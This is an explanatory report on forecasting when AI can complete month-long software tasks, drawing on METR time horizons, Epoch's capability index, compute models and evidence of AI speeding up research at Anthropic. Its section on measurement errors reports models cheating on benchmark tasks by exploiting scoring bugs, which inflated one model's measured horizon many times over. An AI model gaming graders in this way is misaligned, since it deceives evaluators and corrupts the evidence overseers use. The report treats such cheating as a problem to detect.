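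For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives exactly 50%. The 80% horizon lies on the same curve, among shorter tasks:

80% horizon = *H* ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ *b*)

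If *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and real models come close to that ratio. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line through the leading models. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time.

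METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can take over any two hours of an employee's day. The horizon also depends on who is timed. Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist in the field might work up to ten times faster. A "month" on METR's scale could be a few days for the person who wrote the code.

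### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot rise in a straight line for long. The score usually follows an S-curve over time, because a test typically has some easy tasks, some hard ones and many in between. It rises slowly while models can do only the easiest tasks, quickly once they begin to solve those of medium difficulty, and slowly again when mostly hard ones remain.

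Converting scores to log-odds straightens this curve. The log-odds of a score *p*, written as a fraction, are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the score nears 100%. Suppose the best model scores 10% one year and 30% the next. The table extends these two results using both methods.

| Extrapolation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
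| Straight line through the scores | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 110% |
| Straight line through the log-odds | 10% | 30% | 62% | 86% | 96% | 99% |

The line through the raw scores is too slow in the middle years and ends at an impossible value.

Before extrapolating test scores, a forecaster should correct them for guessing and faulty questions. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, so the useful scale starts there. Faulty questions lower the top of the scale. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 96%. A forecaster who ignores this ceiling will see the log-odds flatten near the top and may mistake bad questions for a slowdown in AI.

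The method also works only once scores have begun to improve. Epoch AI finds that after performance on a task has improved substantially as developers scale up their models, it tends to keep improving predictably.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark covers only a few years of progress. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many of them into one long scale. Each model gets a capability *C*, each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is:

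score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The ratings of two models can be compared even if the models have never been tested on the same benchmark, through benchmarks that each shares with other models. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never played each other.

METR uses the same S-curve but measures difficulty by human working time, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores. The ECI therefore does not require timing people, but its points do not correspond to any amount of work.

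### First dates for the month-long task

On 8 May 2026 METR charted an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. The number of doublings from there to a working month is:

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's trend line through models since 2024 gives 89 days, and its line through all models since 2019 gives 196 days. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months (about 128 days).

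| Doubling time | Horizon used for the fit | Time for 5.75 doublings | Month-long task at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50% | 512 days | October 2027 |
| 4.2 months | 80% | 24 months | May 2028 |
| 196 days | 50% | 1,127 days | June 2029 |

The running question is whether the trend reaches the target by the end of 2028. It does if the doubling time is shorter than 168 days, or about five and a half months.

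Only the institute's rate describes the 80% horizon. Applying METR's two rates to it assumes that *b* stays the same across model generations, so that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. The evidence roughly supports this. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 5.2 times its 80% horizon. If newer models were becoming more consistent as well as more capable, *b* would rise and models would manage the month-long task sooner than METR's rates imply.

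Small errors in the starting point change the projected dates only slightly. Naam gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would bring the dates forward by one to two and a half months.

### Choosing which trend to extend

The first and last dates are 20 months apart because they use different fitting windows. A long window includes more models, so lucky and unlucky results average out. But most of the years since 2019 predate the training method behind the recent gains, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A window that starts in 2024 reflects the current method better, but it is so short that a few unusual results can tilt the trend line. METR (2026), which released a revised test suite called Time Horizon 1.1, also reports a trend for an intermediate window. Models since 2023 have doubled their horizon every 131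 days, which would put the month-long task at the end of May 2028.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning started with a small share of developers' compute, so its share could grow very quickly for a while, but this rapid growth has to stop once it takes up a sizable part of the total.

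*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the steepest line. It refits the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's table lists GPT-4's time horizon as 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed the easy range during the years that make the recent trend look fast. The 80% horizon crossed it later, with GPT-5 at 25 minutes in August 2025. There is no such easy range between three hours and a month, at least up to the length of the longest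 tasks.

#### Exponential or faster

A constant doubling time is an assumption. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, because a person who can manage a week-long project needs few new skills for a month-long one. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.2 months and each one after it takes 10% less time. AI would then reach month-long tasks in December 2027 instead of May 2028. This assumption also makes the horizon infinite by November 2029 (4.2 ÷ 0.1 = 42 months), so it cannot hold for long. Small changes to the 10% figure also move that date a lot.

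The best recent evidence for faster growth comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

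Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at released models can still argue for a steady rate with one jump at Mythos. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

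One company's rate of progress is also a poor measure of the frontier's. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the leading models as a group a gain of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's ECI since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version since August 2025. That is a modest acceleration at most. A constant doubling time still seems the better default for the next two years, with faster growth as a serious alternative.

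#### 50% or 80% reliability

The running question uses the 80% horizon because many real tasks require a success rate above 50%, as Fox also notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. However, the 50% horizon can be estimated more precisely from a given set of tasks, because it sits on the steepest part of the curve, and faulty tasks affect it less. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible because of errors, a system has to pass 89% of the valid ones to score 80%, but only 56% of them to score 50%.

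The 80% horizon is currently about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so it has the practical advantage of staying within the range of METR's tasks for longer. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound for the 50% horizon.

#### One measure or several

*Against the METR graph*, Transformer's critique of how people use the chart, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. That is a reason to start with it, but checking it against a second measure, ECI, can still expose an error. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The horizon would therefore double every 4.3 months if ECI rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4. It would reach the month-long task in May 2028 at the slower rate and in February 2028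 at the faster one.

The agreement with the 4.2-month estimate is encouraging, but the two are not independent, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR has tested. Both measures also favour skills that computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration in three metrics, mostly of programming and mathematics, but none in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the current generation of "reasoning" models, so the test might have missed a change. Still, a forecast about work in general should not treat the programming trend as typical. For software alone, these estimates point to the first half of 2028, with the long window as the slow case.

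### How the measurements go wrong

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its tasks include many that the model fails. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, almost any higher horizon fits the data equally well. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, but Metavert reports that only 5 of them take a person 16 hours or more, so one extra success on those five changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. As a result, the confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

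Wide intervals are the clearest sign that a test suite is running out of sufficiently hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already called the suite nearly saturated. An interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. Extending the fitted line, which averages over many models, is therefore safer than extrapolating from the latest result alone.

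Cheating can distort results more than noise does. Some models find ways to pass the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a bug in the program. In June 2026 METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at even the fastest rate in the table. The difference is so large because a trick works as well on a long task as on a short one. If cheated runs count as successes, the success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, and the fitted curve reaches 50% only at a length far beyond nearly every task in the suite.

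Cheating cannot be detected from scores alone. Someone has to read what the model did, then publish its score both with and without credit for the cheating. A forecaster who sees one model score far above the trend line should check for cheating before concluding that the trend has changed.

Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. It also fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for cheating. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over 5.75 doublings, the shorter doubling time moves the forecast date for month-long tasks almost four months earlier. METR later corrected an error in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This affects the forecast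 less, because a 20% drop is only about a third of a doubling.

Other benchmarks become outdated in the same way. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that questions from many widely used ones have leaked into training data. They recommend adding new test questions every month or keeping the questions secret. Epoch AI is less concerned about leaked or over-practised questions for forecasts several years ahead, because developers also tuned models to earlier benchmarks and the related abilities improved anyway.

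METR's results may also be too low. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programming tools in which people use them. The post attributes much of the practical improvement during 2025 to those tools.

### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers publicly available models and abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

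The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from May, models would be able to finish month-long tasks in January 2028. The doubling time is a little longer than METR's earlier figure of 89 days, but the tasks have also changed, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

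The working-week horizon that Faisal reports could also serve as a newer starting point, but using it requires the success rate, which Faisal does not give. METR's headline figures normally refer to a 50% success rate. If this one does, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra had an 80% horizon of roughly 8 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Naam's figures support this reading, since they imply an ECI-based estimate of nearly 9 hours for OpenAI's models at 80% success.

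A month-long task is 4.4 doublings away from 8 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2027. Even with a doubling time of 194 days, almost the slow rate from the long window, it would reach them by the end of 2028. If the working-week figure already refers to 80% reliability, month-long tasks are only two doublings away and AI would reach them in spring 2027, but the ECI comparison makes that unlikely.

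Each of these dates is based on the assumption that whatever has been driving the trend will continue. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate that slower growth in compute could delay this milestone by seven years.

The difficulty of measuring a month-long horizon could also prevent a yes. A yes depends on a measured horizon, and METR needs a good number of tasks at least a month long to measure one. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take seven and a half years of paid work. Testers can estimate the times instead, but the result then depends partly on their guesses. The chance that someone demonstrates a month-long horizon by the deadline is therefore lower than the chance that a system has one.

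### What the method cannot reach

An extrapolation needs at least two results that differ, and tests of some abilities have not produced them. METR's new suite includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Once a few generations of models have taken the grading task, a forecaster can estimate when models will match people at it. The design task has no trend to extrapolate, because the log-odds of a zero score are minus infinity, and a zero is as consistent with success next year as with success in 2040.

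Success on test tasks may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. Naam estimates that in OpenAI's own research, the company's models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own tasks.

Extrapolating benchmark scores cannot show when AI will reach general human-level ability, and Epoch AI gives two reasons for this limit of its own approach. First, existing benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI, so nobody knows how close to general ability a system will be when it has solved every benchmark. Second, nobody can say when that will happen, because AI has made progress on only some benchmarks. New methods can suddenly improve performance in an area where models had struggled,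 as reinforcement learning did for reasoning, and these jumps are hard to predict from past scores.

Epoch AI treats its extrapolations as a minimum, a list of tasks at which AI will probably keep improving. Month-long software tasks belong on that list because METR has a rising series of results for shorter tasks of the same kind. There is no such series for "any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human", so a date for that capability can't be extrapolated from a trend and needs another basis.

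## Modelling what happens when compute slows or AI speeds up research

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue as before. A forecast made this way for the month-long software task could be too early, because compute may grow more slowly from 2028, or too late, because AI systems now do part of the work of developing better AI. The trend alone cannot show how much either change would matter. Compute, research staff and AI's abilities all grew together for years, so the trend would look the same whichever of them caused it. To estimate the effect of changing one driver while the others stay the same, the forecaster needs a causal model, which states what drives progress and how strongly.

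### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of this kind in November 2025. It starts from *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method produces an equally good model with half the operations, effective compute doubles. The time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency:

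*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The growth rates are logarithmic, so quadrupling every year counts as twice as fast as doubling every year. The elasticity *ε* measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, and experiments also use compute. The model borrows an equation from the economics of innovation, with *E* for the compute spent on experiments:

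rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If *E* grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too:

growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*

Suppose that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's research compute, which grows at rate *g*. Then *C* and *E* both grow at rate *g*, and combining the equations gives:

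growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × *g*

Everything in front of *g* is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast and takes twice as long to double. A forecaster can estimate the constant by dividing the horizon's past growth rate by compute's. For OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the two rates were nearly the same, so the constant is about 1. Separate estimates of *ε* and *λ* ÷ *β* (0.454 and 0.95) give 0.89, which is reasonably close.

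#### The test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in size and compute. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

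A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906. The slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for each family's own level on each benchmark. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

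The test covered only two families, and a slight curve remained even after the adjustment. If the curve is real, each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain, and a slowdown would delay progress more. In a version of the model with such a curve, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Because the test holds the algorithms fixed, it also cannot check the other half of the theory, that experiments are what makes algorithms improve.

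#### The seven-year delay and the running example

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, the slowdown delays when AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, AI reaches this point seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the necessary progress has to happen after the slowdown starts.

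The seven-year figure now looks too high for this task, because AI has improved faster than the old trend. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about an hour by May 2026, but METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Spending on compute has also kept growing quickly since the projection.

This version of the running example starts in May 2026, when the 80% horizon was 5.75 doublings short of a working month. TrendForce's server forecasts imply that new compute will grow, on a logarithmic scale, at 70% of the recent rate in 2027 and about half of it in 2028. The table shows when the horizon would reach a working month on that path and on two simpler ones.

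| Doubling time before any slowdown | No slowdown | Growth halves in January 2028 | Growth falls to 70% in 2027 and half in 2028 | Growth halves in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | October 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 4.2 months | May 2028 | September 2028 | April 2029 | September 2029 |
| 196 days | June 2029 | November 2030 | June 2031 | November 2031 |

At the middle rate, the longest delay is 16 months. A slowdown starting in 2028 adds only four months, because AI has made most of the required progress by then. The path based on TrendForce's figures misses the end-of-2028 deadline by four months, but it is probably too pessimistic for the leading developers, since they have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. The compute model therefore makes a yes less likely but still possible.

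All these dates depend on the assumption that experiments, not research labour, limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and also test a version of their model that includes labour. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast. However, it assumes that labour grows only as fast as OpenAI hires people, about 1.6-fold a year. AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster.

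### When AI does the research

If AI systems do research, better algorithms lead to more research, which leads to better algorithms. Some forecasters expect this loop to cause a "software-only singularity", runaway improvement that needs no additional chips. Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

The labour version of the compute model allows a rough calculation. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 1% to the effective supply of researchers. The further improvement this eventually brings is:

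return per round = labour's share in research × (*λ* ÷ *β*) = 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64%

The next round brings 64% of that, and so on. The rounds add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 times the original improvement. This boost is large but fades, so progress still needs growing compute. If a 1% improvement brought a further 1% or more, each round would be at least as large as the last and progress would sustain itself.

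The figures are too uncertain to show which case is real. If experiments did not limit research, the return would be 0.95%, just short of the threshold. Better algorithms could also make AI researchers cheaper to run and more capable. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then add more than 1% to research labour, and an addition of 1.6% would be enough to reach the threshold. But labour's share would probably fall if researchers became abundant while chips for their experiments stayed scarce.

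#### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known model with such feedback is the one behind *AI 2027*, released with the scenario in April 2025. It forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolates the trend in METR's 80% time horizon to the length a forecaster thinks such a system would need, which one forecaster put at six weeks and another at ten years. The other method estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. Both methods shorten the forecast to account for AI's help with research.

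In the time-horizon method, the forecasters put 45% of the weight on growth that is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then:

time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1

The total never exceeds 10 × *T*, however large *n* becomes. The model's central value for *T* was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months from any starting point. An AI system starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the model's value for early 2025, would reach month-long tasks after 28 months. One starting from one second would take 39 months. Starting with a horizon 900 times shorter would therefore delay month-long tasks by only 11 months, compared with 44 months if the doubling time were constant.

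A physicist and blogger who writes as titotal made this one of the main objections in a long critique in June 2025. The blogger also argued that the model's makers had given little reason for the 10% figure, which was the same in every simulation, and that the model fitted past data poorly when run backwards. Many other curves fit the same data and give very different dates. Because the model had neither a strong theory nor a good record of matching data, titotal thought people should not base life decisions on it.

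The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted some of the criticism. A bug in the code that handled research speed-up had moved the median date forward by nine months and explained much of the poor fit to the past. After the group fixed every problem that titotal and another critic had found, and made a few improvements of its own, the median date from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also agreed that many curves fit the data.

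But it defended faster-than-exponential growth and said it should have given this more weight. Its main argument is that METR's scale measures AI against people. An AI system that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect growth to speed up at some point, if such a system is possible, but a weak reason to think that the speed-up has already started or that 10% is the right size. The forecast date depends on both the start and the size of the speed-up.

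The AI Futures Project also argued that people have to act on some view of the future, for example when deciding whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus judgment is better than judgment alone. This seems right if users treat the dates as very uncertain. Corrections moved the median by 27 months, almost as long as the 28 months originally forecast between the model's release and a superhuman coder.

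### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

For a year the dispute lacked direct evidence from inside a company that was automating its research. METR provided some on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's records and about 15 interviews. Its main finding, quoted by Zvi, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but is also very uncertain about that estimate.

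METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the compute model's central assumption, that progress speeds up only when compute grows faster, harder to defend than it was in 2025. The model could still hold if Anthropic expanded its compute for experiments unusually quickly, or if a new training method brought a temporary gain.

Under the compute model, doubling the pace of AI progress without faster compute growth would require algorithms to improve much faster than before. The AI Futures Project expects scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year. If the pace of overall progress doubled while compute kept its old growth rate, algorithms would now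 be improving more than 50-fold a year, about three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. The 50-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on a very uncertain estimate of past algorithmic progress, but evidence of a doubling would include a sharp rise in algorithmic efficiency. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, which is not public.

Staff surveys give much higher figures, but these are harder to interpret. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, Infobae reports. Even if researchers write code 12 times as fast, the company does not move 12 times as fast, because they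 still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's small staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It also criticised the report for overlooking the chance that research would speed up substantially before full automation.

Experiments are an alternative to asking people, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low.

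Because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence, readers have to take much of the estimate on trust. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, and promises an analysis by Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic, saying the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

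Anthropic's published estimates also show a speed-up, though a smaller one than METR's. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure for the same capability index is 1.9, which is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. These estimates draw on largely the same data, so their agreement adds little to METR's finding.

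### The AI Futures forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project. They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They calculate from METR's figures that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (This is AI's contribution alone, whereas the 1.7 in the Haiku card covers all causes.)

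| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill in choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
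| A toy model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's main model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecasters now all expect this milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

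The results of the six methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Several methods use figures from Anthropic or its staff, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the largest influence on their new forecasts. If METR's low figure of 1.3 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is only about 1.2. One version of Lifland and colleagues' main model assumes that figure for May, which would mean no acceleration since then.

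The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the main model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. When something happens that a model gave such a low probability, either the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths or the model is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure assumes that the world is on a fast path. Lifland and colleagues look for mistakes in the model but reach no firm conclusion about the cause. They also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the overall picture.

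### How strong the evidence for feedback is

A company can progress twice as fast without AI improving itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump in Anthropic's scores with Mythos. The company might have caught up with competitors, or used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at the same rate. AI might also have learned general skills for long tasks, which would speed up progress on tests of those tasks. The fourth explanation was a feedback loop between AI and research, but Todd doubted at the time that this was the cause.

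METR's later investigation weakens the explanation based on training compute, but other evidence still suggests that part of the acceleration came from a change of method. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found in three capability measures to reasoning models. A new kind of model can steepen the trend without steepening it further the next year. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

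AI does make a difference to research. In a letter of 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". He then asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Inc. Russia summarises the letter's evidence. Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, AI agents now do almost six working days' worth of work per researcher each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, using these agents in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

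These figures measure how much research work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Six days of agent work may include many failed attempts and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. The institute also found no fully autonomous development of a new model at Anthropic. Its letter says that AI could speed up progress considerably in 2027, but that a shortage of compute, a lack of new data and AI's difficulty with ambiguous results could slow it. The institute writes that it remains "highly uncertain", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Much of the institute's data comes from the developers, so its letter gives METR's finding only limited independent support.

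The evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore stronger than the evidence for self-sustaining feedback. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident. A forecaster could reasonably treat self-sustaining feedback as a serious possibility for 2027, but should not include it in the central forecast.

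### Observations that would separate the models in 2027

The doubling time is the simplest thing to watch. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon and assumes a 4.2-month doubling time until the end of 2026. From January 2027, it shows the horizon growing half as fast, at the same rate or twice as fast.

| Growth of the horizon from January 2027 | 80% horizon at the end of 2027 | Month-long task |
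|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 30 hours | September 2029 |
| Unchanged | 80 hours | May 2028 |
| Twice as fast | almost 600 hours | September 2027 |

The three paths are far enough apart that even a rough measurement could tell the highest from the lowest. A horizon near 80 hours would be harder to interpret because a slowdown in compute and help from AI could cancel out, so a forecaster would also need to know how quickly compute had grown.

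The most useful evidence would come from a developer whose compute grew more slowly than before. The compute model implies that the developer's progress would slow in proportion, with a lag of some months. If progress held steady or sped up, research labour would have to matter more than it does in the model. TrendForce expects the sharper slowdown in 2028, so an industry-wide test may come too late, but individual companies could run short of chips or money sooner.

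Anthropic's pace of progress should stay near twice the old rate or fall back if a new training method caused most of the acceleration, but rise to three times the old rate and beyond if the feedback is self-sustaining. Threefold is a convenient threshold because METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined rapid acceleration as a more than threefold increase. Other companies' leading models should also improve faster, since OpenAI uses large numbers of agents too. So far, their combined progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has accelerated only modestly.

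The share of research that AI does will probably keep rising whichever model is right, so it is weaker evidence about which one is. In a comment Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's figures and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happened while AI models improved no faster than in 2026, it would suggest that experiments were limiting progress.

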